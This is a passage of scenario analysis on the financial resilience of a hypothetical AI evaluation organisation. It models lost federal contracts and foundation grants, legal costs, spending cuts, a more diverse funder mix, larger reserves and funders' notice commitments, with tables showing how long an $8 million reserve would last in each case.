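Suppose the example evaluator loses its $2 million in federal contracts and half of its $13 million in foundation grants. It would then have $11.5 million a year to pay for $20 million of work, and its $8 million reserve would cover the $8.5 million annual shortfall for about 11 months. If it also paid the $1.5 million in legal costs at the start, the reserve would last about nine months.

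Cutting spending makes the reserve last much longer if the evaluator acts quickly. A 20 per cent cut would save $4 million a year, including $1.6 million from closing the team that did the federal work. If notice periods delayed the savings by three months, the reserve would last almost 15 months after legal costs. If the board waited another three months in the hope that donors would return, the reserve would last only 12 months. A 30 per cent cut that took effect after three months would make it last two years, but the evaluator might have to abandon a major line of research. To balance its budget without new income, the evaluator would have to cut spending by 42.5 per cent.

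A different mix of funders would make the same shock smaller. In the wider mix below, the evaluator still raises $20 million.

| Source of income | Present mix | Wider mix |
|---|---|---|
| US foundations | $13 million | $8 million |
| British donors | $3 million | $4 million |
| American individuals | none | $3 million |
| US federal contracts | $2 million | $1 million |
| Commercial clients | $2 million | $4 million |
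| **Lost in the shock** | **$8.5 million** | **$5 million** |

The next table shows how long the $8 million reserve would last with each mix. The spending cut is 20 per cent and takes effect after three months.

| What happens | Present mix | Wider mix |
|---|---|---|
| Shock alone | 11 months | 19 months |
| Shock and $1.5 million in legal costs | 9 months | about 16 months |
| Shock, the same legal costs and the spending cut | almost 15 months | 5½ years |
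| Shock and legal costs of $750,000 a month, with no spending cut | 5½ months | about 7 months |

The wider mix is much better in the third row because the spending cut covers most of the shortfall, but this assumes that the other donors stay. If half the money from American individuals disappeared too, perhaps because they feared losing their tax deductions, the reserve would last about 26 months. Under the heaviest legal costs, the choice of funders makes little difference, and the evaluator would need insurance, free legal help or a defence fund to last a year.

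The wider mix would also take years to build. Individual donors expect attention from senior staff, and more commercial work could raise doubts about the evaluator's independence, especially if the new clients were AI developers. An extra $2 million in reserves would be simpler. It would extend the evaluator's survival from almost 15 months to 20, assuming the present mix, the same legal costs and a 20 per cent cut.

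The evaluator could also ask each foundation to promise a year's notice before it stops paying. If all of them agreed, the evaluator would lose only its federal contracts in the first year. After legal costs, it would start the second year with $4.5 million in reserve and, without cutting spending, would last about 18 months in total instead of nine. Foundations may resist, and they would probably insist on an exception if the law forbade them to pay. But the evaluator could negotiate the promise in its next round of grants, long before it could replace its largest donors.
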